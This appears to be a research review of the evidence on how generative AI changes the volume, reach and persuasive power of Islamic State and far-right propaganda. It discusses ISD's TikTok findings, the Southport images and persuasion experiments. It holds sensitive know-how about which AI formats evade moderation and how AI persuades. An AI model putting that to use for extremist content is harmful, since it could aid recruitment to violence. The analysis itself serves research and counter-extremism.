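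The assumption is most likely to fail when an outlet's reason for adopting AI is related to its output. Suppose the first outlet turned to AI because its only designer had been arrested, and without AI it would have dropped to 30 items a month. The true effect is then 30, three times the estimate. Or the outlet might have been run by energetic people who like new tools and were expanding anyway, in which case the estimate of 10 is too high. The estimate is too low if the second outlet reposts the first one's AI-made posters or quietly uses a chatbot for translation, because part of the rise being subtracted is then due to AI.

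When outlets differ in size, the estimated effect of AI depends on whether growth is measured in items or percentages. If an outlet using generative AI went from 40 items to 60 while a comparison outlet went from 8 to 10, subtracting the comparison outlet's two-item increase would leave an AI effect of 18 items. Applying its 25 per cent growth to the first outlet would give an expected 50 items and an effect of 10. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, so the researcher has to argue for one before seeing the results.

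Chance variation can also obscure the effect. If items appeared independently at those average rates, the estimate from one month before and one month after would have a standard error of √(60 + 40 + 50 + 40), or about 14, which is larger than the effect. With twelve months on each side, the standard error falls to about 4, giving a 95 per cent interval from roughly 2 to 18. Real outlets publish in more concentrated bursts than this assumes. Thirteen IS media offices once released videos about refugees within two days of each other, evidently on instruction. With campaigns like that in the data, a year on each side may not be enough.

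AI's effect on extremist output is hard to measure because researchers rarely know which extremists have adopted AI or when. Using ChatGPT's release as the starting date for everyone leaves no group of outlets without access to compare with. Researchers could instead compare kinds of output within a single outlet. AI helps a great deal with translations and posters but very little with genuine battlefield footage, so a rise in translations and posters relative to footage would suggest that AI was having an effect. But footage also depends on how much fighting there is, and the BBC's figures show how quickly that can change.

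The closest real case comes from state propaganda. A 2025 study in PNAS Nexus by Wack, Linvill, Warren and colleagues compared articles that a news website with ties to Russia published before and after it began using generative AI. They found that the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects afterwards. The study is some of the best evidence that a working propaganda operation, rather than volunteers in a laboratory, has used AI to publish more.

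Several things that made the site suitable for study don't hold for most extremists. It kept its own archive of dated articles at a stable address, whereas supporter channels lose theirs to moderators. It used the model mostly to rewrite news that others had already published, which commercial chatbots are less likely to refuse than a request to praise a massacre. The site published text, while 88 per cent of the IS releases in Zelin's week were visual. Most importantly, it could leave its articles up. Such an operation gains from every extra article, but a supporter whose account lasts a week may be limited by how fast he can open new ones. The result shows that AI can increase the output of a text operation that can keep its articles online, as a few extremist websites can, but it is weak evidence about young supporters posting on TikTok.

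### Wells's case for slow adoption

In a September 2025 article, Wells argued that AI had had a limited impact on terrorism. He saw little evidence that extremist material online had surged, that propagandists were reaching new kinds of people, or that AI-made material appealed more to its audience. He thought the clearest sign of this limited impact was that uses of AI did not build on one another. The AI news bulletins of 2024 had not become an established method, and ordinary audio, video and image editing remained the main way of making propaganda. However, he noted that AI material was more widespread on the far right than among jihadists.

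He then asked why organised criminals had taken up the same tools faster than terrorists. Criminals use AI for fraud, fake identity documents and sexual images of children, and they can buy chatbots without safeguards. He was not convinced that terrorists lack the skills or money, because many of the tools are free and simple. He also doubted that moderation explained the difference, since platforms that fail to stop ordinary terrorist content are unlikely to be stopping AI-generated content. He thought it was not enough to say that ageing, hierarchical groups resist new technology, because old and hierarchical criminal groups have adopted it. The remaining explanations were ideology and the possibility that terrorists had tried AI, gained little and decided that their existing methods worked well enough.

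Of these claims, the best supported is that output has not surged, at least for official media. Official IS output stayed low through 2025, and al-Azaim's fell. The claim is weaker for supporters and the far right, because there is no earlier count to reveal a moderate rise.

The argument about repetition has held up less well. In February 2026 ISD wrote that IS supporters had "experimented" with AI for uses including newscasts, audio versions of written texts and new videos of dead ideologues, which is close to Wells's own description. By September, though, ISD could sort much of the AI video it found on TikTok into three recurring formats: football crowd scenes, dance clips and cartoon remakes of official propaganda. Some supporters were turning the group's news bulletins into anime. Different people were repeatedly using the same templates, the kind of established method that Wells had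 not yet seen. The videos came from young supporters, and their style drew more on TikTok than on the 2024 newsreaders.

The scale was still small. In a six-month study, ISD found 150 videos from 71 accounts, or about two each, and only limited similar material on Instagram and Facebook. Its researchers relied on keywords and TikTok's recommendations, so the true number is certainly higher. For comparison, IS alone was releasing more than 70 official videos a month in early 2015. In his earlier paper, from March 2024, Wells presented as realistic a future in which every supporter had easy tools and together they flooded the internet with material of uneven quality, some of it leading viewers to official propaganda. ISD found similar material, but far less of it than Wells described.

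The comparison with organised crime needs more care, because Wells supports it mostly with examples of criminal use, a type of evidence he treats cautiously when it concerns terrorists. But one of the fields he discusses, child sexual abuse imagery, does have a count. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such imagery online and has it removed, identified 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its analysts' methods and effort may have changed, but not by enough to explain a 260-fold rise. So when AI transforms the supply of a type of illegal material, even an imperfect count can show the change within a year.

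Nobody has published a comparable pair of figures for extremist video, so a similar jump may have gone uncounted. That seems unlikely for official media, which specialists still watch closely. A jump in supporters' output would have to be hidden in places that ISD, Europol and Tech Against Terrorism don't search well, such as closed messaging groups.

Fraudsters who send AI-written messages find out within days whether people pay, and can drop the tool or use it more, while propagandists see views and comments but seldom learn whether a video recruited anyone. This could make extremists slower to commit to AI where it works and slower to give it up where it doesn't. Wells expected extremists' use of AI to rise simply because more people, especially young people, were using it in daily life. He warned that analysts would then have to work out whether extremists had gained a new capability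 or were only doing what everyone else does.

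## How far AI-made propaganda travels

Counts of what extremists publish don't show how many people see it. Most evidence on reach comes from the view counts that platforms show beside each post, which are harder to interpret than they look.

### What a view count records

According to *About view counts*, X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, whether in the feed, in search results or on a profile. One person can add several views, including to their own posts. Views of posts embedded on other websites don't count. TikTok documents its public counter less clearly. Winnin, an analytics company, quotes TikTok's website as saying that it counts the times a video starts to play, excluding replays. TikTok's *Video play metrics* (2024), a guide for advertisers, lists separate counts for plays of at least two seconds and at least six. A one-second play would therefore probably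 add to the public count but not to the advertisers' counts.

View counts include people who watched in disgust as well as admirers. Some of the AI videos that ISD found on TikTok in 2026 were meant to taunt Shias, Yazidis and Christians, and one put a victim of an IS massacre in a fake advertisement for potato chips. Bots can also add views. After three girls were fatally stabbed in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024, a TikTok account with no history posted AI-made protest posters that drew 57,000 views. CREST reports that Tech Against Terrorism linked the posters' spread to networks of bots.

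Comments give some idea of how an audience reacted, but few viewers write them. ISD describes a Facebook meme about an IS execution that had 74,000 views and 261 comments, or about one comment for every 280 views. Most of the comments praised IS.

Removal makes reach harder to measure afterwards. ISD counted 73 posts on X that recirculated material from the 2024 Moscow attack and drew 22 million views, about 300,000 each, before they came down. An analyst who started looking a week later would have seen none of them. Even ordinary TikTok posts disappear quickly. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), Steel, Ruths and colleagues tried to collect every post from one hour of April 2024. Users or the platform had already deleted about 23 per cent of them, and another 23 per cent had become private.

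### ISD's study of TikTok

The largest published figure for the reach of AI-made jihadist material comes from the study ISD published on 8 September 2026. Over six months, its researchers watched videos from observation accounts that never followed, liked or commented. They found some of the makers through TikTok's recommendations, then searched for keywords associated with those makers, such as attackers' names and certain hashtags. Once an account had watched five of the videos, its feed began to suggest more without further searching.

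The 150 videos they found, from 71 accounts, had more than 5.4 million views in all. Every video featured a jihadist ideologue or attacker. ISD sorted the makers into three communities, using the focus of their videos and clues such as usernames, avatars and profile text:

- "Purist Slop Jihadists" support IS, al-Qaeda or a similar group. They remake its propaganda with popular AI filters so that other extremists will watch and share it.
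- "Total Christian Death" supporters belong to the True Crime Community, an online fandom of mass killers. They celebrate jihadists who attacked Christians, and present this as revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the Christchurch mosque shootings of 2019. Many use the number 269, the death toll of the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka that year.
- "Shitposting Slopagandists" have no fixed cause. They use terrorist violence to get attention and mock victims.

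Members of all three communities share and comment on one another's videos. ISD names the Total Christian Death community as a main driver of production, alongside supporters of IS and other groups. The most popular videos featured Zahran Hashim, who led the Sri Lankan bombings. ISD does not break down the 5.4 million views by community, so the total without the trolls is unknown.

The videos averaged 36,000 views each, but the counts varied widely. A clip that placed an attacker in a football crowd had 187,000 views. Two SpongeBob videos about the Syrian government, both by the same user, had 34,500 and 3,970. One account posted 25 anime versions of official IS propaganda between June and August, which drew 137,000 views in total, or about 5,500 each. These remakes were among the videos closest to the group's own message, and they averaged less than a sixth of the overall mean, though they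 had been online for three months at most.

ISD gives no median, so the reach of a typical video is unknown. It also does not say whether 187,000 was the highest count. If it was, at least 29 videos must have contributed to the total of 5.4 million. Otherwise, a few videos with a million views each could account for most of it. Views on TikTok are usually concentrated in a small share of videos. *#TulsaFlop* (2020), a study of 80,682 TikTok videos, found that the top 1 per cent received 76 per cent of all plays, while 86 per cent of videos had 1,000 plays or fewer.

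The way the researchers found the videos probably raised the mean. Recommendation systems tend to suggest videos that are already doing well. Searches can also favour popular videos, and *The Invasion of Ukraine Viewed through TikTok* (2023) reports that hashtag searches returned results in descending order of views. *WhichTok?* (2026) found that Apify, a commercial collection tool, returned videos with higher view counts than either mode of TikTok's own interface for researchers.

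Steel and colleagues' sample covers nearly every TikTok post from one hour that was still online. Its posts had a mean of 2,533 views, and the most common count was only about 100. ISD's mean is 14 times higher, but its sample came from a search for striking videos, so the difference doesn't show that AI or jihadist content attracts more views.

The videos also had different amounts of time to gather views. On 2 September, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active, and by 8 September all 71 had been removed.

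### What other Islamic State material draws

ISD's TikTok study has no comparison group of jihadist videos made without AI, so its count of 5.4 million views can't show whether AI increased the videos' reach, reduced it or made no difference. Because the study searched for AI items, it also can't show their share of views. The search may also have made AI seem more common than it was, since watching AI clips led TikTok to recommend harmless AI videos to the observation accounts as well.

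The closest comparison is ISD's earlier study of IS supporters, which covered December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers searched Facebook for simple keywords, then traced the users who engaged with the accounts they found. They stopped at 350 accounts, although the network looked much larger. One video of an IS fighter addressing the camera had more than 77,000 views but only 101 shares, according to 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026). ISD does not describe this video as AI-made, nor the last three collections below, two of which consisted mostly or entirely of clips from official IS videos.

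| Collection | Platform | AI-made? | Videos | Views | Mean per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All videos in ISD's September study | TikTok | Yes | 150 | 5.4 million | 36,000 |
| One account's anime remakes | TikTok | Yes | 25 | 137,000 | 5,500 |
| A Bengali-language supporter's clips | Facebook | Not described as AI | 8 | 359,000 | 45,000 |
| A supporter outlet's clips | Facebook | Not described as AI | 126 | 600,000 | 4,800 |
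| One account's pro-jihadist videos | Instagram | Not described as AI | 90 | 709,000 | 7,900 |

The two AI collections fall between the highest and lowest of the others, so the table shows no sign that AI makes a large difference either way. A moderate difference could easily go unnoticed, because the platforms count views differently and ISD presumably singled out these accounts for their high numbers. The most-viewed single non-AI items also match the AI ones. An IS video on TikTok had 249,000 views, and an Instagram clip of the group's flag waving in slow motion had 231,000.

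ISD's analysts recorded higher engagement than they had seen before with terrorist content from individual IS "influencers", supporters who post under a personal brand. They could not tell whether the cause was weaker moderation, the way the platforms work or new tactics. Moustafa Ayad, who wrote the study, told 404 Media that platforms had cut the trust and safety teams that find and act on misuse.

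Other research makes weaker moderation a plausible explanation. In *Forgetting the basics?*, McCafferty (2026) identified 158 pro-IS Facebook accounts in January 2026 that shared official, branded propaganda with little attempt to disguise it. All 158 were still active in March. They had 375,788 followers combined, though some people may be counted more than once and followers may not see every post. An account that survives for months can build an audience whether or not it uses AI, whereas all 71 of the TikTok accounts were gone by the time ISD published.

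### The Southport disorder

The best-known example of an AI image reaching a large audience during violence followed the Southport killings of 29 July 2024. Less than three hours after the attack, according to CREST, an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI-generated picture of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress outside Parliament, beside a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. It drew about 900,000 views. False claims that the attacker was a Muslim or a migrant spread at the same time, and anti-migrant riots followed in many towns.

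Posts that needed no AI drew far more views in total. DIGIT reports an Amnesty International estimate that the false claims about the attacker's identity received 27 million impressions within 24 hours. The AI picture's views equal about 3 per cent of that. Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025) reports that another anti-migrant account, Radio Genoa, drew at least 11 million views with its posts on the stabbings and riots. One of those posts, a real clip of a British man's arrest captioned "He doesn't look British", had more than half a million views, fewer than the AI picture.

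The best comparison within a single account comes from *The Weaponisation of AI* (Buarque, 2025), which covers all 388 posts that one verified X account published between 4 July and 4 August 2024. The account had spread false information about the Southport attacker. Buarque and an assistant coded the posts separately, and each found 39 AI-generated images that promoted the "great replacement" or related conspiracy theories, which claim that migrants are replacing white Europeans. These images made up 10 per cent of the posts and averaged 1.14 million views. *The X factor* (Buarque, 2026) reports that this was nearly three times the average for other content and that one image had 11 million views.

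That single image does not explain the gap, because the other 38 still average about 880,000 views, more than twice the figure for other posts. Time online does not explain it either, because the posts were collected on 19–26 October, at least 76 days after the last one appeared, and most had probably received nearly all their views by then (Buarque 2025, *How ‘verified accounts’ on X fuelled far-right riots in the UK*).

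A more serious problem is that all 39 images promoted conspiracy theories, and Buarque found that posts with such imagery received roughly 30 per cent more amplification than other content, whether or not AI was involved. About 113 posts from the same account promoted the theories without AI images. Comparing their views with those of the 39 would help to separate the effect of the message from the effect of AI, but Buarque doesn't report that comparison. If the account posted more AI images during the riots, when interest in the subject was highest, the timing would also have raised their average views. The result is consistent with Buarque's conclusion that AI images can significantly increase a post's potential to go viral, but a dramatic hand-drawn picture might have done as well.

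In a broader sample, AI's advantage was much smaller. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users shared search results with AI imagery about 1.15 times as often as other results. The AI posts were also newer, so they had less time to collect shares.

### Does more content mean less attention for each item?

Sceptics doubt that cheaper production will bring extremists a larger audience, because AI lets everyone else publish more too and nobody has more time to watch. TikTok's size supports this view. Steel and colleagues estimate that users posted 269 million items on a single day in 2024. In *SILC* (2026), a study of how apps deliver short videos, 100 volunteers who donated their TikTok histories had seen an average of 332 videos a day. At that rate, about 90 people would watch 5.4 million videos in six months. The viewing that ISD measured was therefore a tiny share of all viewing on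 the platform.

However, an average across TikTok can hide a small group of people who watch a lot of this material. The 5.4 million views could have come from several million people who each saw one clip by chance, or from 50,000 who each saw more than a hundred. ISD's observation accounts were receiving a steady supply after five videos, so a person who lingers on a few may soon see many more.

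The argument also assumes that extremists and everyone else increase their output at similar rates. If extremists post 1,000 of every million videos and everyone triples their output, the extremists' share stays at 0.1 per cent. If only the extremists triple theirs, it rises to about 0.3 per cent. The gap in AI use between the AfD and its mainstream rivals suggests that adoption can be uneven, though no comparable figures exist for violent groups.

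Events can also increase the attention available. In the hours after the Southport attack, a huge audience wanted news and explanations, and anyone who could make a striking picture immediately was well placed to reach it. The sceptics' argument applies better to an ordinary week, when a supporter's new cartoon competes with everything else in the feed.

IS also had plenty of material before AI. One TikTok account that posted excerpts from official videos of the group's early years received more than 283,000 views, and ISD found decade-old propaganda with audiences in the hundreds of thousands. A shortage of videos probably did not limit the group's reach, which supports the sceptics' conclusion, though for a different reason. Supporters already had more propaganda than platforms would let them show, so making more may matter less than how long their accounts survive.

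If attention limits how far propaganda travels, views per post should fall as the number of posts rises. Testing this directly would require data on both over several years. ISD's TikTok study covers only six months and gives a single total for each measure, so it can't show whether that happened.

### A matched comparison

A better study would compare AI and non-AI posts from the same accounts in the same weeks, which would hold constant the number of followers, the platform and, roughly, the news. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, made a similar comparison using 559,149 LinkedIn posts by 106,968 authors. A detector scored each post from 0 (no AI) to 1, and the researchers compared posts by the same author, adjusting for month and weekday. Each 0.1 rise in the score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions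 and comments, which compounds to about 16 per cent across the whole scale. This is far smaller than the nearly threefold gap on Buarque's X account, but LinkedIn posts are very different from jihadist video, and reactions are not the same measure as views.

Wu and colleagues also found that ten features of the posts, most importantly length and the absence of links, accounted for 92 per cent of the association. A researcher who compared only posts of equal length and style would therefore have found almost no advantage for AI, even if AI was the reason the posts were longer. Propaganda researchers face the same choice of what to compare, and the right choice depends on their question. Comparing an anime remake with the original IS video isolates the change of style, while comparing all of an account's AI posts with all its others also captures any change in subject.

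The comparison should start from a list of supporter accounts that researchers compiled without regard to AI, and should include every post from those accounts. The coders who decide which posts are AI-made should not see view counts or comments. Popular videos attract more comments pointing out that AI made them, so coders who read the comments would recognise AI more often in popular videos than in obscure ones.

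Medians matter because one hit can dominate a mean. Suppose an account's five AI videos draw 300, 400, 500, 600 and 187,000 views, and five made without AI draw 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200. The means are 37,760 and 1,000, which makes the AI videos look about 38 times as popular. The medians are 500 and 1,000, so the typical AI video drew half as many views. But propagandists may care more about the occasional hit than the typical post, so a study should also report how many posts of each kind pass a high threshold, such as 100,000 views.

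A post's total views depend partly on how long it stays online. ISD suspects that some anime remakes escape moderation, though it does not know why. If a remake stays up for ten days and the original for two, and each draws 1,000 views a day, the remake ends with 10,000 views and the original with 2,000, though their counts were equal after two days. Researchers can separate a post's appeal from its time online by comparing view counts when posts are the same age and recording when each post disappears. They would have to collect posts as they appear, because they would otherwise miss those that platforms remove soonest.

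The study would also need to be fairly large. If views typically vary by a factor of ten from one post to the next, it would need about 175 posts of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in views. ISD's 71 accounts supplied only about two AI videos each, so it would need many more accounts or a longer period. Platforms could do this more easily than outsiders, since they can log views by the hour and keep the figures for posts they delete. Meta already estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules.

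## Experiments on quality and persuasion

View counts show that a video reached people, but not whether they believed it or acted on it. Those questions concern quality, which has three parts that researchers have to measure separately. Production standard is how well made an item is, including its picture, sound, editing, grammar and, in a translation, accuracy. Credibility is whether someone who knows a group's output would believe the group made the item. Persuasive effect is the difference between what people think or do after seeing an item and what they would have thought or done without it.

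An item can score well on one measure and badly on another. A shaky phone video of a real attack is poorly made but credible. A fluent machine translation of a dull sermon may pass as official without persuading anyone.

### Production standard

In *AI Extremism*, a VOX-Pol report, Baele and Brace (2024) list lower quality among the risks extremists run by using generative AI. They also point out that AI brings in people who would otherwise have made less propaganda, or worse propaganda. Average quality can therefore fall even if nobody's work gets worse. Suppose a skilled designer makes ten posters a month that coders rate 8 out of 10. Thirty beginners, who could have made posters rated 3 by hand but never made any, now make one AI poster each, rated 5. The average drops from 8 to 5.75.

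Rating propaganda on polish also assumes that its makers want polish. After the Dublin riots of November 2023, far-right accounts shared AI images of heroic, muscular Irishmen. Baele and Brace judge the images obviously fake and think they were meant to raise morale and glamorise the rioters, not to fool anyone. Baele's handbook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites a related argument that even plainly artificial images can condense a complicated narrative into a meme that spreads easily. For these images, and for the deliberately crude TikTok videos that ISD found, it would be better to test whether the intended viewers recognise the reference and whether other people copy the format. Polish still matters for a theological text, where a translation error could embarrass the group.

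*More is More* (Baele, Brace and Naserian, 2025) demonstrates methods for analysing thousands of images. It is sometimes listed alongside work on AI-made propaganda, but it tests neither credibility nor persuasion. It analyses more than 30,000 images from incel platforms with two kinds of software. One groups similar pictures without guidance, and the other learns from labelled examples to find particular objects. Studies that rely on people to code images rarely get beyond a thousand. Human coders also agree well on whether a picture contains a weapon or a symbol, but much less on what story it tells. Software like this could show that a group's imagery had changed after 2022, but not that the new pictures were better propaganda.

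### Credibility as a group's own work

The AI-written IS paragraphs and incel posts that specialists rated as credible come from *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, by Baele, Naserian and Katz. The team produced them by adapting GPT-3, a language model that predates ChatGPT. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide to the work, describes thousands of outputs, many of them too poor to convince any informed reader. Most of the rest became credible only after a specialist had corrected small mistakes, such as places that didn't fit the story, and a small minority were convincing without changes. Longer texts needed more correction, but this last finding is probably out of date because language models have improved so much since then.

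The researchers then surveyed academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of this kind of language. One survey used paragraphs from IS magazines and the other used incel posts, and both mixed genuine texts with fakes. In one task, the experts judged whether each text came from the movement, without knowing that AI had written some of them. They attributed the fake IS paragraphs to IS in 87 per cent of their evaluations and the genuine ones in 86 per cent. In another task, the researchers told the experts that some texts were synthetic. The experts then did only slightly better than guessing and reported little confidence in their answers.

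This is strong evidence that a person working with a model could, several years ago, imitate the style of IS at paragraph length well enough to confuse academics who study it. It is weaker evidence about what supporters would accept. The pool of experts was small, because few academics have the publications the survey required, and each expert saw isolated paragraphs. A supporter sees a whole magazine, with a logo, in a channel he already trusts or distrusts. These cues could expose an impostor whose prose was perfect, but they would also help a real IS outlet that used AI, because supporters already trust its channel. The experiment is therefore most informative about impostors and unaffiliated fans.

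General-purpose models may do worse than adapted ones, because extremist communities use slang and coded terms that outsiders miss. *IYKYK* (2025) drew on 19.4 million posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the forum Incels, and found that seven general models were unreliable at recognising and interpreting the in-group language. Understanding slang and producing it are different skills, but a model that misreads a community's terms will probably misuse some of them too.

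In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI engineer and YouTuber, trained a model on posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, an extremist forum, and had a bot publish tens of thousands of new ones there. According to Baele's chapter, human users took a long time to understand why the board had become so busy. Individual posts passed as genuine, though their number puzzled people. However, fake posts are easy to pass off on /pol/ because its users are anonymous and have no reputations to check.

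### Persuasion by a single text

In the best-known early experiment on propaganda, Josh Goldstein and colleagues (2024) compared AI-written articles with real covert propaganda from foreign influence campaigns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives results for 8,221 participants, reading an AI article raised agreement with its claim by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real propaganda. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

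Later comparisons of written messages had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared AI and human persuasion. It reports the difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses. The pooled g was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.048 to 0.093, so any average difference in those studies was very small.

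Another experiment tested articles from a real propaganda operation, the Russian-linked news site that published more after it adopted AI. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that researchers gave 880 American adults articles about the invasion of Ukraine from before or after the change. Readers' agreement with the articles and their ratings of the site's credibility did not differ significantly between the two periods. A sample of that size does not rule out a modest difference. If half the participants read each kind of article, the 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.13 standard deviations either side of the estimate.

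AI has roughly matched human propagandists at writing persuasive static text, but has not clearly beaten them. A group that replaced its writers with a model would produce articles faster and with less labour, and the articles would probably persuade about as many readers as before.

### Persuasion by conversation

Conversation differs from static text because a model can respond to each person's objections immediately and talk to many people at the same time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and the conversations were more persuasive than a static AI-written message.

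*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points more than the control, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. AI moved them by about 13. The debaters had researched the issues for about eight paid hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

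AI's lead depended on how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. A poster or a ten-second clip can't hold hundreds of words, so this advantage applies far more to chatbots and private messages than to the propaganda that most studies count.

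Changing people's stated views is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions under their own names. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Versions that changed attitudes more did not reliably produce more signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

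| Experiment | Participants | What they met | Effect of AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | 8,221 | One article | +21.2 points in agreement | Human propaganda, +23 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human rivals | 6,923 | One conversation | About +13 on a 100-point scale | Elite debaters, +8.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 | One conversation | +12.8 and +19.7 points in signing | Unrelated AI chat |

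The rows use different scales, so a larger number in one does not mean stronger persuasion than a smaller number in another.

These effects fade. In the *Levers* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate change remained after a month. Hackenburg and Wagner's team followed up with 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after a separate fundraising experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single encounter therefore has little lasting effect. But people drawn into an extremist scene rarely have only one, and none of these results shows the effect of daily messages.

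### Why researchers do not test recruitment to violence

To test recruitment directly, researchers would have to show recruitment material to randomly chosen people, withhold it from others, and see who joined a violent group. If the material worked, the experiment would have helped to cause violence against people who had never agreed to take part. Researchers normally reveal the purpose of a study when it ends, as the petition team did, but they could not be sure that this would undo a successful recruitment. The law is another obstacle. Baele, Brace and Naserian note that most countries with large research sectors ban or severely restrict storing images from terrorist organisations, let alone sharing them.

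Even without these objections, violence is too rare to study in an ordinary trial. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would turn to violence without seeing the propaganda, and that seeing it doubled the rate. A trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers therefore study substitutes. They test persuasion on taxation or welfare instead of a violent cause, recruit online survey participants instead of sympathisers, and measure whether people agree with a statement or sign a petition instead of whether they join a group. Some studies come closer to harmful beliefs. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite studies in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories and others in which it persuaded people to abandon them. Other studies use no human participants. For *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026),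 researchers had some AI agents try to persuade others and then measured the targets' stated positions. Support for violent protest at first fell in both the targeted agents and the control group. After about ten turns it was slightly higher in the targeted agents, and their willingness to go to war was higher throughout. Language models have no friends, grievances or fear of prison, so these results can suggest hypotheses about people but can't test them.

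Experiments that test policy views on average survey participants could overstate or understate how well extremist propaganda persuades people to support violence. Someone with no strong view on a policy is probably easier to persuade than someone deciding whether to support killing, which would make the published effects too large. But an angry, isolated teenager who already watches attack videos may be much easier to move towards violence than the average participant, which would make the published effects too small. Ethical limits rule out the studies that could show which error is bigger.

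### From the experiment to the feed

Researchers running a survey experiment make sure that participants read the message, but a person scrolling through TikTok can leave after a second. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers built their own chatbot, had American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

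The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects would have been shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings.

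Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the quiet-persuasion group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who received one, which is only a fifth of 0.36. Rare exposure therefore roughly halved the effect, and passing remarks were about five times weaker than sustained arguments. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received 2.4 times as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds more.

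The users were also more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Propagandists who try harder to persuade may lose their audience in the same way.

The comparison with extremist material is imperfect because people who ask a chatbot about holidays are not looking for politics, whereas some viewers of jihadist videos are. A recommendation algorithm can also show those viewers more political content than Velez's chatbot showed its users, so getting them to see the material is much less of an obstacle. Most experiments hardly reach such viewers, since survey samples consist mostly of people with no sympathy for a violent movement.

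Experiments also test propaganda without the community around it. On a supporter channel, a video comes with approving comments, running jokes and people to talk to afterwards. This could make each video more persuasive, because viewers see others accept it. Or viewers could be persuaded mostly by the relationships, so that the quality of any one video hardly matters. Hackenburg and Wagner's team acknowledge that the persuaders and participants in their own work were strangers, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If personal ties matter most in recruitment, better AI videos would change little, while chatbots that build a relationship with one person over months could change more. No experiment described here tested that kind of relationship in an extremist setting.

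### Small averages and susceptible people

Small average effects do not rule out Broekaert and Clarke's worry that AI propaganda could win over a handful of people. Suppose that one viewer in 1,000 is susceptible, and that an AI video raises their chance of joining a supporter channel by ten percentage points but has no effect on anyone else. Among 100,000 viewers, the video would produce ten new members, but the average effect would be 0.01 percentage points, far too small for any of these experiments to detect. A study the size of Goldstein's would include about eight susceptible people.

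The petition study produced action mainly among people who already sympathised, and a violent movement also needs sympathisers to act. Baele, in *Perspectives on Terrorism*, finds highly unequal patterns throughout extremist online spaces, including in individual behaviour. Where a few people account for much of the activity, the average user's behaviour is a poor guide to the group's.

Other studies, however, do not suggest that AI moves a small group of ordinary participants far more than everyone else. Velez and colleagues found that quiet persuasion had no larger effect on people with weaker or stronger initial opinions, and that the open conversation, if anything, had less effect on those with stronger ones. Hackenburg and Wagner's team compared AI with human persuaders across 49 subgroups. AI's advantage was significant in 45 of them, where it varied only from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Neither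 team set out to recruit extremist sympathisers. The heaviest users of extremist material may also be so committed already that a new video would do little to change their views.

If the susceptibility argument is right, AI-made items should affect sympathisers more than they affect other people, and more than comparable human-made items affect sympathisers. Both comparisons need testing, because if an old IS film would have moved sympathisers just as far, their response is no evidence of an AI effect. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers would need about 800 sympathisers. If sympathisers made up 1 per cent of the public, that would mean screening some 80,000 people, which is expensive but possible. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Similar trials with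 sympathisers could use messages that argue against violence, which would show how open they are to persuasion by AI without pushing anyone towards harm.

Platforms could run a different test by reducing exposure. A company introducing a better filter for AI-made extremist videos could switch it on in randomly chosen regions first, then compare how many users in each region went on to follow supporter accounts. This would measure how the videos affect behaviour close to recruitment among the people who watch them. To isolate AI's contribution, the company would need to run the same test on extremist videos made without AI.

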